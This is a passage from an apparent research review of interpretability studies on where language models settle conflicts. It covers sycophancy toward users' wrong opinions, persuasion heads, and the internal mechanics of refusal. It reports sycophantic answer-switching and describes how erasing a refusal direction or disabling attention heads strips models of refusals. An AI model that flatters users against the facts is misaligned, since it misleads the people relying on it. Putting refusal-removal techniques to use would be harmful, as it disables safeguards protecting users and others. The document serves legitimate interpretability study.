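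Sun and colleagues describe the earlier heads as reading persuasive keywords. From the text of an option, these heads direct about 40% of their attention to the passage. The name of the wrong answer gets far more than its share of that attention, but over half still goes to ordinary words. The heads also do not depend on matching a name. When the researchers replaced "Herodotus" with "the Father of History" and made similar changes throughout, persuasion became less effective, but the same decision heads still had the largest effects.

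These heads are also useful when a model ought to change its mind. In a separate test, a story first lacked the information needed to answer a question and then supplied it. Moving L17H24's output from the informed prompt into the uninformed one produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases. So persuasion appears to exploit a normal route by which context affects an answer. (The researchers could also reduce persuasion by training a small correction to the decision heads.)

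### How a bare opinion reaches the last position

A user who just says "I believe the answer is (B)" gives no argument. Chen and colleagues studied this simpler case and faced a problem that affects any patching experiment with letters as answers. Copying activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it can change the model's answer from "B" back to "D", its original answer. But patching any component that helps carry the answer letter will have this effect, even if the component has nothing to do with the opinion.

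The prompt with swapped labels is the control, because its answer changes from "D" to "B" without any opinion. A component that matters in both comparisons probably helps find or express the answer. If it matters only when there is an opinion, it probably helps process the opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the last token's vector into the swapped-label run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. Patching into the opinion run began to have an effect at about layer 12. For several layers, the vector contained information that pushed the model towards hydrogen while the logit lens still showed all four letters near chance. So the turning point Wang and colleagues saw at layers 16 to 19 comes after the opinion has started to affect the outcome.

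Individual heads showed the same separation. Up to layer 16, a head's effect in the swapped-label run correlated only weakly (0.26) with its effect in the opinion run. From layer 17 the correlation was 0.85, so largely the same heads mattered whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. Chen and colleagues call the important earlier heads "opinion heads" and the important later ones "answer retrieval heads". Probes could decode the user's option from the opinion heads, but the correct answer only weakly. From the retrieval heads, they could decode whichever answer the model went on to give.

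The researchers removed the opinion's influence from four opinion heads by replacing their outputs with those from the plain run. This cut the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the test set contained only questions on which Llama had followed the opinion. The opinion takes effect between layers 12 and 16 of 32, roughly a third to a half of the way through the model.

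The effect was less concentrated in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Patching ten heads lowered the rate to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, and patching twenty lowered it to 13.1% in Gemma. Switching off a single head raised accuracy when the prompt contained an opinion by up to 44% in Llama, compared with 16% in Mistral and 18% in Gemma.

The strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had in the base model, whereas the retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both. Instruction tuning can apparently make a model more responsive to opinions without changing how it retrieves an answer.

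### What the opinion heads carry

Opinion heads could carry the answer "hydrogen" or only a pointer to the option the user prefers. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one question into an unrelated one and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Opinion heads had about a fifth of the effect of retrieval heads. The researchers conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a pointer, which loses its meaning in a prompt without the option it refers to.

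That reading is reasonable, but weak transfer between prompts may have other causes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that seemed to select an operation, such as adding or subtracting clock times. In one case, removing a small group of heads harmed the model's answers, and restoring their leading head repaired most of the damage. Moving the heads' state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely, but moving state from a control prompt that did not change the operation had an even larger effect. Quirke argues that such a head may carry broad context from its prompt. An opinion head could do the same, in which case its output would also lose most of its effect in an unrelated question.

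There is better evidence that the opinion heads respond to the user's view in more than one form. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, the effects of early heads correlated at 0.85 with their effects in the multiple-choice test, and eight of the top ten heads were the same, so the heads probably don't just track letters. Eight of the top ten also matched when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and again when the user objected to a correct first answer and proposed another.

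Sun and colleagues found that persuasion changed the vectors for the option tokens, whereas here the opinion goes straight to the last position. The order of the prompt may explain the difference. In the two-turn version of the experiment, the user states the opinion after the options. Because tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, the vectors for the options contain no information about the opinion, and some attention head has to move it directly to the last position. In the experiments with persuasive passages, the argument came before the options and could change how the model represented each one. If so, attention can settle the conflict by at least two routes, and a monitor or correction designed for one could miss the other.

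### Swapping attention between versions of a model

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested the role of attention using four kinds of misleading cue: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier reply presented as the model's own, an irrelevant remark about one of the wrong options, and a worked example with the wrong label. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring eight attention heads to the state they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting errors across all four kinds. Restoring eight randomly chosen heads reversed at most 8%.

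They then compared two successive training stages of the same model. The later stage, which used reinforcement learning, generally made models respond more strongly to cues. The researchers ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, leaving the rest of its computation unchanged. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. For example, if training had raised a cue's effect from 30 to 40 percentage points, a 70% shift would raise the effect in the earlier version to 37 points.

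The six layers were 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo, at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.53. Tulu failed the first check because some random sets of layers had as much effect as the middle ones. Those sets included layer 17, which has the most important of the heads that pass on the cue's influence in Tulu. When Gupta and colleagues excluded that layer and the other layers with relevant heads, no random set moved the effect by as much as 30%.

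Tulu-3-8B is built on Llama-3.1-8B, so three separate studies of closely related Llama models have found layer 17 important in selecting or passing on the answer. Other model families may use a different depth. The swap also explains only why one version of a model is more suggestible than another, not why either gives in at all.

### When the user only expresses doubt

Chen and colleagues also had the user question a correct answer without proposing another, saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer, and the correlation across early heads fell to 0.27. Some heads contributed to the error only when the user expressed doubt.

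After the user objected, probes could still read the original correct answer from several of these heads. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads identify the earlier answer in order to suppress it, so the model chooses another. Patching shows that the heads help turn the model away from its first answer, but the evidence that they do so by suppressing it is less direct. The result comes mainly from Llama, which changed its answer on 38.6% of questions when the user merely expressed doubt. Mistral did so on 10.7%, with a similar change in the heads involved, and Gemma on only 0.8%, too few to analyse.

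In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models that wrote free-form answers. Probes detected information about giving in throughout the residual stream and the MLPs, but among attention heads only a few in the middle layers held it clearly. Steering those heads reduced the rate of giving in from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B. Steering the MLPs was much less useful, even though probes could accurately detect the information there.

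These heads attended unusually strongly to the user's words of doubt, as the attention view predicts, but they also attended to the model's own reply once the model had begun to give in. Some of what the probes detected may therefore have resulted from the change of answer rather than caused it.

Behaviour at different stages of training gives another reason to treat doubt separately. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 versions of models from five families, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers after a bare objection, whereas every version with further training abandoned its answers more often. This fits the finding of separate heads, although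 behaviour alone cannot show which heads a model uses. Yao and colleagues also note that Genadi and colleagues found the opposite in base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which gave in to a bare challenge about half the time.

### Whether attention makes the choice or only influences it

A defender of the late view can accept that opinion heads exist but deny that they settle the conflict. Restoring those heads to their plain state removes the opinion from the last position. A late stage that weighed both sides would then also choose helium, because hydrogen would have lost its main support. The drop from 100% to 13.5% therefore shows that the opinion heads are needed for the model to adopt the opinion, but not that the outcome is fixed once they have acted.

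The evidence from the decision heads is harder to explain this way. Moving one head's attention back to the correct option alone restored much of the correct answer's probability, even though the persuasive passage stayed in the prompt and the head could still copy information only from the persuaded run. The late layers did not reverse this change, though they often should have if they independently compared the argument with the facts.

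Still, L17H24 does not account for the whole effect. In the version of the experiment that replaced names with descriptions, patching it recovered 67% of the correct-answer probability lost to the passages. In the main experiment, two heads in Llama-3's last two layers, L30H27 and L31H1, each restored more than 11 points. These heads may only amplify a choice made in layer 17, as late layers seem to do in ordinary multiple-choice questions, or they may contribute to the persuasion themselves. Patching one head at a time cannot show which.

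The decision heads, which make the selection, sit at relative depths of 0.53 to 0.67, which overlaps with the range that other researchers call late. In Llama, the choice of option and the first sign of it in the logit lens both come at about layer 17. The two views differ mainly over whether weakening the opinion's signal after that point could still change which option the model chooses.

It is also unclear how far the account applies beyond short answers in small models. Chen and colleagues studied only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their test without answer options measured only the first token of a short reply. Gupta and colleagues found that their shared heads contributed only modestly to free-form sycophancy, and that the effect was spread over more heads in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5. Testing every head takes more computation as models grow. Pandey tested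 every head in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, but could not do so for models of 32 billion or more on the available hardware.

Even a group of attention heads that looks specialised may account for only a small part of a layer's effect on behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three forms of sycophancy and found dedicated heads for one of them. Removing all of that form's highest-priority heads at once disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. The form's representation was compact and easy to read and steer, but the computation behind it was spread across shared components.

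## The view that resolution is spread across depth: the case of refusal

On this view, components in many layers each push the model toward one response or another, and its response depends on their combined effect. Removing any one component should change little, but removing enough of them across several layers should change the response. Much of the best evidence concerns refusal.

### One direction in many layers

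The best-known finding about refusal seems to be evidence against this view. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Erasing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

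But refusal can depend on a single direction without being decided at a single layer. The researchers erased the direction at every layer and token position, which shows that refusal depends on it somewhere in the model, but not where. They added it at only one layer, but every later layer could still read it. These experiments therefore can't distinguish a model in which one layer determines refusal from one in which twenty layers each respond a little to the same direction.

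The direction may also combine two stages of the decision. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests in the study and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by adding harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later, at the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

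To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues gave a model a harmless instruction and then asked whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", even though such steering could make the model refuse the same instruction when no question followed. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it, so detecting harm does not settle whether the model refuses.

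It is unclear what the harmfulness direction represents. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument that a direction taken from the instruction token may track the vocabulary of harmful requests rather than the harm itself. The steering result counts against this, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial figure of 23% fell to zero in a stricter test that matched steering strength and used a random direction for comparison.

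### A trigger with a small effect

If a model can detect a sensitive request without refusing it, some other component has to connect detection to refusal. Frank (2026) looked for that connection in *How Alignment Routes*. In Frank's earlier work on four models, linear probes distinguished politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones with 94% to 99% accuracy, yet the models responded to the sensitive questions very differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

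The main analysis used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and pairs of prompts with the same sentence structure, one politically sensitive and the other a neutral control. The detection signal formed at layers 15 and 16, a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.44. In layer 17, attention head L17H17 attended to the sensitive word, but in the control prompt it attended to punctuation. Later heads, the strongest of which were in layers 22 and 23, attended mostly to formatting and increased the push towards refusal. Frank calls L17H17 a gate or trigger and the later heads amplifiers.

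Four tests support this account, and they rank the heads quite differently:

- **Direct logit attribution** measured how much each of the model's 1,152 heads pushed directly towards refusal. Heads near the output dominated, led by one in layer 35, and L17H17 came only 292nd.
- **Weakening the detection signal** inside one head at a time showed how much that head's use of the signal mattered. L22H7, an amplifier, closed 8.8% of the gap between the sensitive and control prompts, and L17H17 came sixth with 1.8%.
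- **Swapping a head's activations** between the two prompts tested its effect in both directions. Giving L17H17 its control activations in the sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the gap (necessity), and giving it its sensitive activations in the control prompt produced 0.34% (sufficiency).
- **Removing L17H17** tested whether later heads depended on it. The direct contributions of five out of six tested amplifiers fell.

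In the second and third tests, the gap is the difference in how likely the model is to produce the answer it gives to the control prompt. An effect of about 1% is tiny but unlikely to be noise. Frank combined the necessity and sufficiency scores, and none of 10,000 random versions of the data scored as high.

However, Frank ran the swap on only ten heads, chosen for their scores in the second test, so a stronger trigger could exist among the other 1,142. Calling the result a refusal circuit in Qwen is also a problem, because the model refused outright only nine times on a set of 120 political prompts. These tests therefore mostly measure a shift in the likelihood of an ordinary answer.

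The evidence for the account is stronger in two other models, because Frank tested them with harmful requests that they did refuse. The table shows the best candidate for a trigger in each model.

| Model | Trigger | Relative depth | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17H17 | 0.47 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13H7 | 0.41 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
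| Gemma-2-2B | L13H2 | 0.50 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In all three, a head near the middle of the network acts before a group of later heads. This could be taken as support for the attention view, since a middle-layer head starts the process, but these triggers have far less control than the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found for persuasion, which could restore much of the correct answer's probability by themselves.

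Model size may also affect how much a single head matters. Frank compared four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same generation, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In every pair, the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model. Frank also screened nine other models, which had heads with small effects, between 1.0% and 4.7% for necessity, but without the removal test there is no evidence that these heads trigger anything.

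### Disabling one head or many

A change in likelihood inside the model may not change its responses, so Frank disabled different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, collected responses to harmful requests, and had human annotators judge 33 responses from each condition without knowing which condition each came from. The intact model refused all 33 requests. It refused 32 with the trigger disabled, and 30 with either five heads in layer 13 or seven in layer 16 disabled. With ten heads from several layers disabled, it refused only 8.

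This is the most direct evidence that control over refusal is spread across depth, because it concerns actual responses and compares groups of heads within a layer with a group across layers. The group across layers was larger, with ten heads rather than five or seven. But size alone doesn't explain the result, because a different group of 26 heads had a smaller effect and left 14 refusals.

Backup heads could also explain why disabling the trigger alone left 32 refusals. The removal test gives some reason to doubt this, because backup heads should contribute more when the main head is removed, and three of the five later heads tested in Phi contributed less. But Frank tested only a few heads, and backups could be among the others.

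In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, disabling groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, even though removing the model's trigger had weakened two later heads. Its refusals may depend on even more components, largely on MLPs, or on heads that the screening missed.

### Counting the components that write a refusal

Reblitz-Richardson measured what each component of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct adds at the position just before the reply. The leading head, in layer 16, accounted for 11.7% of the attention heads' measured effect. The top ten together accounted for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model's components added at that position. None of the top ten heads simply copied a harm signal from the request, so the heads do not seem to be carrying the same signal in parallel.

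Other studies also give MLPs a substantial role, which is hard to explain with an account based only on attention. Frank attributes about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B to MLPs. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of how to edit a model's weights so that it refuses selectively, attributes refusal mainly to MLPs in two clusters, one in early layers and one in late layers, with little in between. This pattern is even more spread out than the others, but it leaves out the middle layers where Frank found the triggers.

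An older experiment suggests that such mixtures also occur outside safety training. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully but never to use a certain word, then had it complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word is "California", the model cannot follow both instructions. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than a thousand, compared with forbidding an irrelevant word.

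The researchers split the model's final vector into 1,057 parts: the original token vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLPs. They then measured the importance of each part by moving it alone from the run with the conflict into the run without it:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i^{\text{conflict}} + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j^{\text{plain}}\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j^{\text{plain}}\Big)\Big]$$

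Here $r_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ to the final vector, and LO is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model's output step is applied to the sum. A strongly negative $I_i$ means the component helps suppress the answer.

Moving the top 35 components, 28 heads and 7 MLPs, reproduced the full suppression. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters have many more components, but the numbers were almost the same, at 36 and 34. The most important head, in layer 18, accounted for only about 12% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Some of the other 1,022 components pushed back towards the correct answer.

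These components worked in different ways. The leading head gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another important head, in layer 31, gave it 0.04%. Some of the heads could also suppress a word that wasn't forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model answered "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers described the assistant as being "from California", the figure dropped to 17.7%, because the suppressing heads now attended to that mention. Restoring the most important head raised it only to 37.3%, so other heads must also have been suppressing "California". In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang and colleagues conclude that these mechanisms resemble "messy heuristics" more than a simple algorithm.

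This is good evidence that many components write the outcome, but writing is only the last of the three stages. Like direct logit attribution, the formula captures only direct effects, so it could miss an early head that made the choice, as direct attribution missed Frank's trigger in Qwen. Counting the components that write the outcome therefore cannot rule out a single source. The Phi experiment is stronger evidence because researchers changed the heads and observed the responses.

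### Whether to refuse and how to say so

Refusal may extend over so many layers partly because the model has to give a reason and find the words, as well as decide whether to refuse. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these parts by comparing two grounds for refusal. A model might decline to find a phone number because the person is a fictional character, or because she is a real private individual in the user's apartment building. The researchers matched each pair of refusable requests with two answerable versions, such as a request for the number of the building's management office, making 213 sets of four prompts.

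The study covered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and versions of them that the researchers had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. At each layer, they measured how the vector at the last prompt token changed between an answerable prompt and its refused counterpart. The changes for the two kinds of refusal were most alike at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.50, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean the same direction). The part specific to missing knowledge stayed near zero through most of the network and became distinct only in the final layers. In those layers, the logit lens linked safety refusals to words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and the shared part to words such as "sorry".

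Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify": the model first commits to refusing and later specifies why. The evidence for the later specification is stronger than the evidence for the early commitment. A peak in similarity shows where the two kinds of refusal look most alike, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer end up answering after that layer. Their search for the responsible heads also complicates the idea of an early commitment. In the Llama and Qwen models, the heads that contributed most to the shared direction were at relative depths of 0.80 or more, while in Gemma they ranged from 0.12 to 0.60. In Llama and Qwen, at least, late heads are therefore still adding to the general refusal signal long after the two kinds of refusal have become similar.

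The style of a refusal can vary more than the decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including safety, limits on the model's abilities and unclear requests. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the categories, with additional features for each category that shape the style. Finding several refusal directions therefore does not necessarily mean that a model decides in several places.

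Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the division between decision and wording in Gemma-2-9B-it. They switched off features associated with harmful requests at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42 and rated the model's compliance from 0 to 5. The average rating rose by 0.05 at layer 9, but by 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31.

The effects at layers 20 and 31 were similar in size but differed in kind. Switching off the same features at layer 31 also made the model more forthcoming about its own system prompt, which is unrelated to harm. When the model still objected to a harmful request, it tended to warn that the request was dangerous instead of saying "I cannot provide instructions". Khindkar and Povarova infer that layer 31 deals with the language of refusal rather than the type of request.

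But layer 20 also affects the wording. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction there to questions about the system prompt, the model mostly kept refusing, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. This would not be expected if layer 20 controlled only whether the model refuses and layer 31 controlled only the wording. The samples were also very small, with 10 to 20 prompts per category in the tests at different layers. The unexpected effect at layer 31 was a rise of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 1.35.

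### Competing pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of these studies use small open models, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning, replace the MLPs. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influence one another and the output.

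In one example, Claude declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together because mixing them produces a toxic gas, though it would advertise either product alone. Across harmful requests more widely, features for particular dangers feed into more general features for harmful requests, which feed into refusal features deeper in the model. Several dozen features were consistently influential across 200 varied harmful prompts. They fell into loose groups by meaning, which the researchers take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier.

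They also suggest how training could produce this arrangement. Features for particular dangers respond mostly to text like that used in pretraining, and a replacement model built only from such text contained very few refusal features. Pretraining may therefore teach a model about many separate kinds of harm, which later training connects to a general refusal. If so, refusal is spread out partly because the features that feed into it had already formed in different parts of the network.

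A refusal from ignorance is the clearest case of several influences adding up. Claude doesn't know the name Michael Batkin, so when asked which sport he plays, it apologises and says that it can't find out. Some features promote naming a sport anyway, but a parallel pathway that promotes the apology outweighs them. The "can't answer" features behind the apology appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, features that signal a known answer suppress these "can't answer" features, and Claude says "Basketball". The reply therefore depends on the balance between pathways. When researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Claude invented a sport for him.

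Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that some interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. For the question of where conflicts are resolved, the most serious limit is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. They can show a signal passing through many features, but not why a head attended to one token rather than another, which, on the attention view, is what resolves the conflict. The graphs missed the decisive step in one case of refusal, where suppressing the same features made Claude refuse when the researchers held its attention fixed but comply when they let it change.

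### Differences between model families, and when the outcome stops changing

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether models refuse on the same basis as one another, which would make a general account of refusal easier to defend. The test compared refusal with moral judgement, using pairs of closely matched requests that the models judged differently. Patching activations from one request into the other shifts both the model's tendency to refuse and its tendency to disapprove. The table shows the share of the full patch's effect that remains when the patch is limited to a few directions that represent moral content in general, or to a single direction for harm.

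| Model | Refusal, from moral directions | Moral judgement, from moral directions | Refusal, from the harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In OLMo, wider moral content adds nothing to the effect of harm on refusal, although the model uses that content in its moral judgements. In Llama, refusal depends on the wider content almost exactly as judgement does. Qwen falls between the two, but 19 pairs were too few to show where. Even in OLMo, with 42 pairs, a direct comparison of refusal and judgement was consistent with no difference. The contrast between OLMo and Llama is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from only one model in each family.

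The models also differ in how late the decision can be changed. In Llama, replacing harmful content with its harmless counterpart consistently reduced the signal for refusal up to layer 14. It no longer did so at layer 16, a relative depth of 0.50, where the average change was −0.014, with a confidence interval from −0.084 to 0.052. This looks like a commitment point in only one direction, because adding harmful content at layer 16 still increased the signal. OLMo and Qwen responded to both changes at the layers where Reblitz-Richardson made the same comparison. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the reasoning generated before the answer could still reverse the decision, so refusal can also build up over generated tokens.

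Many components can contribute to a refusal even if, past some layer, removing the cause of the refusal makes no difference. Reblitz-Richardson found that attention heads and MLPs together produce refusals in Llama much as they do in OLMo, yet Llama's decision seems to be fixed by the middle of the network. A long list of contributing heads is therefore not enough to show the gradual fading that the spread-out view predicts. Showing it would require measuring the size of the competing signal's effect at every layer, on enough prompts to distinguish a slow decline from a sudden stop, and the 36 pairs behind the Llama result are probably too few for that.

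## Why different methods place the same decision at different layers

The late view and the attention view both draw on studies of how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives in to a wrong opinion on MMLU questions. The layers reported by Wang et al. and Chen et al. range from 12 to 32. Comparing their measurements separates disagreement about the model from disagreement about what "resolved" means.

### One model, seven measurements

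The layers are numbered differently in the two papers. Chen and colleagues number them from 0 to 31. Wang and colleagues refer to a layer 32, which exists in a 32-layer model only if the numbering starts at 1. Their layer 19 is therefore probably Chen and colleagues' layer 18. The table gives both the published numbers and a common count from 0.

| Event | Method | Published layer | Counting from 0 | Source |
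|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion starts to affect the outcome | Patching the last token's vector from the plain run into the opinion run | about 12 | about 12 | Chen and colleagues |
| Answer letter reaches the last token, with no opinion involved | The same patch into the swapped-label run | 17 | 17 | Chen and colleagues |
| Answer becomes readable | Logit lens, four letters only | 17 | 17 | Chen and colleagues |
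| Preferences with and without the opinion separate | Decision score | 16–19 | 15–18 | Wang and colleagues |
| User's option becomes dominant | Decision score | about 19 | about 18 | Wang and colleagues |
| Output distributions start to separate | KL divergence, whole vocabulary | about 24 | about 23 | Wang and colleagues |
| Output distributions differ most | KL divergence, whole vocabulary | 23 or 32 | 22 or 31 | Wang and colleagues |

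The two papers agree in the middle rows. Two different methods also agree when they are used to answer the same question. With the logit lens, the correct letter's probability was 0.23 at layer 16, slightly below chance, and first exceeded 0.4 at layer 17, where patching into the swapped-label run also began to work. But patching the last token's vector gives layer 12 or layer 17 depending on which prompt receives the patch, so the choice of comparison can matter more than the choice of method.

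KL divergence probably rises late because the answer letters come to dominate the output only in the late layers, which is a simpler explanation than the deeper change in representation that Wang and colleagues propose. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and in the middle layers the answer letters may hold very little of the total probability. Suppose that B and D together hold 1%, split 0.2% to 0.8% without the opinion and 0.8% to 0.2% with it. The preference has reversed, but this adds only about 0.008 to the divergence. If the two letters held all the probability, the same reversal would add about 0.83. The divergence can therefore stay small long after the preference between the letters has changed.

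The numbers fit a single sequence in which the opinion reaches the last token from about layer 12, the model puts an option into output-ready form at layers 17 and 18, and later layers make that option more probable. "Resolved" could refer to any of these steps, so up to about layer 18 the two views differ mostly in what they mean by the word. They also disagree about where the model commits to an option, which is a question about the model itself, but none of the seven measurements locates that point.

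The decision head L17H24 is missing from the table because Sun and colleagues found it in Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier release than Llama 3.1. Both releases have 32 layers, and Sun and colleagues also count from 0, so the head is in the same layer where the answer becomes readable in Llama 3.1. This match fits the sequence, but it doesn't show that the same head makes the selection in Llama 3.1.

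### Signals that are not yet in output-ready form

The logit lens can place a decision at too late a layer because it detects only one of the formats in which a model can represent that decision. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a model that answers questions about images, shows that a choice can pass through several formats. The researchers patched the vector at every text token and every layer, using prompts for which different kinds of copied information would produce different answer letters.

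The token that names a shape carried the request up to layer 19 and a pointer to the answer around layer 20. The pointer then moved to a colon later in the prompt, where it controlled the answer from layer 23 to layer 29, most often at layer 24 (78.6% of cases). The colon carried the letter itself only from layer 30. A logit lens that looked for letters would probably have shown little before layer 30, although the pointer had already determined which letter would appear.

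A probe can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a decision happens too early. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a probe could read information about the correct option at the end of a multiple-choice prompt's list of options. Patching the part of the vector that the probe used had little effect there, and a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. Relying on the probe alone would have placed the decision several tokens too early, and the same can happen with layers.

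### Why a successful late patch shows little

Wang and colleagues patched Llama at its final layer, where replacing the vector is close to replacing the answer. When they moved activations from opinion prompts into plain ones, the model agreed with the wrong option 47% of the time. Without any patch, it agrees 46% to 49% of the time on first-person opinion prompts that state a level of expertise, so the experiment seems to have moved a finished answer from one run to another.

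Patches in earlier layers have the same problem to a lesser degree. A patch also carries over what the layers below it computed, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so success at layer N shows only that the information arrived at layer N or earlier.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines how a model matches names to descriptions. In its experiments, copying the vectors at certain marker tokens restored less than 5% of the original preference before layer 13 and more than half at layer 16. The figure passed 90% by layer 16 on one set of prompts and by layer 19 on another. Copying from any later layer also restored the preference, so a researcher who tried only a much later layer would have succeeded but learned almost nothing about where the preference originated. Separate experiments set a lower limit by blocking attention to the name in chosen layers. Blocking it in layers 0 to 11 did no harm,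 and the two methods pointed to the same range.

Late patches can also work for reasons unrelated to depth. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied facts that a model gets wrong even though its activations contain the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced every attention and MLP output in the last quarter of the layers with outputs from another prompt about the same fact. This recovered the first token of the right answer in 75.6% of 45 cases, compared with 6.7% for outputs from a prompt about a different fact. Replacing the same number of components at random depths recovered 77.8%, and replacing a band in the middle layers recovered 62.2%, so the late-layer result is not strong evidence that late layers have a special role.

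The transition near layer 17 may not be specific to conflicts either. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) tested a Llama-3 model on sums, which contain no opinion or false passage. In early layers, changing the answer required patching the tokens before the last one. After about layer 16, patching the last token alone transferred the answer, and patching all the others had a negligible effect. The model seems to gather what it needs at the last token around this depth whatever the task, which may be why an opinion becomes visible there.

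For arithmetic, the model no longer needed attention once the information had reached the last token. Researchers could test whether the same holds for the conflict by switching off attention at the last token from layer 18 onwards. If Llama still answered "hydrogen", then settling the conflict would not require later heads to attend to the prompt again. This would rule out only one version of the late view, because MLPs could still select between two answers already present at the last token.

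### Finding the component that started the process

Direct logit attribution misses effects that pass through other components, so it ranked the trigger head that Frank identified in Qwen3-8B only 149th of 1,152 heads on a set of 24 prompt pairs and 292nd on a set of 120. The method is therefore a reasonable guide to which components write the answer, but a poor guide to which component started the process.

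Replacing a head's output tests its total effect but can't always show how two important heads are related. L30H27, a head near the end of the Llama model that Sun and colleagues studied, could be passing on the choice made at L17H24, or it could be amplifying a signal that L17H24 also sends directly to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other route unchanged. L30H27 would be an essential link if cutting the route from L17H24 to it removed most of the persuasion effect, and an amplifier if most of the effect survived.

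### Self-repair

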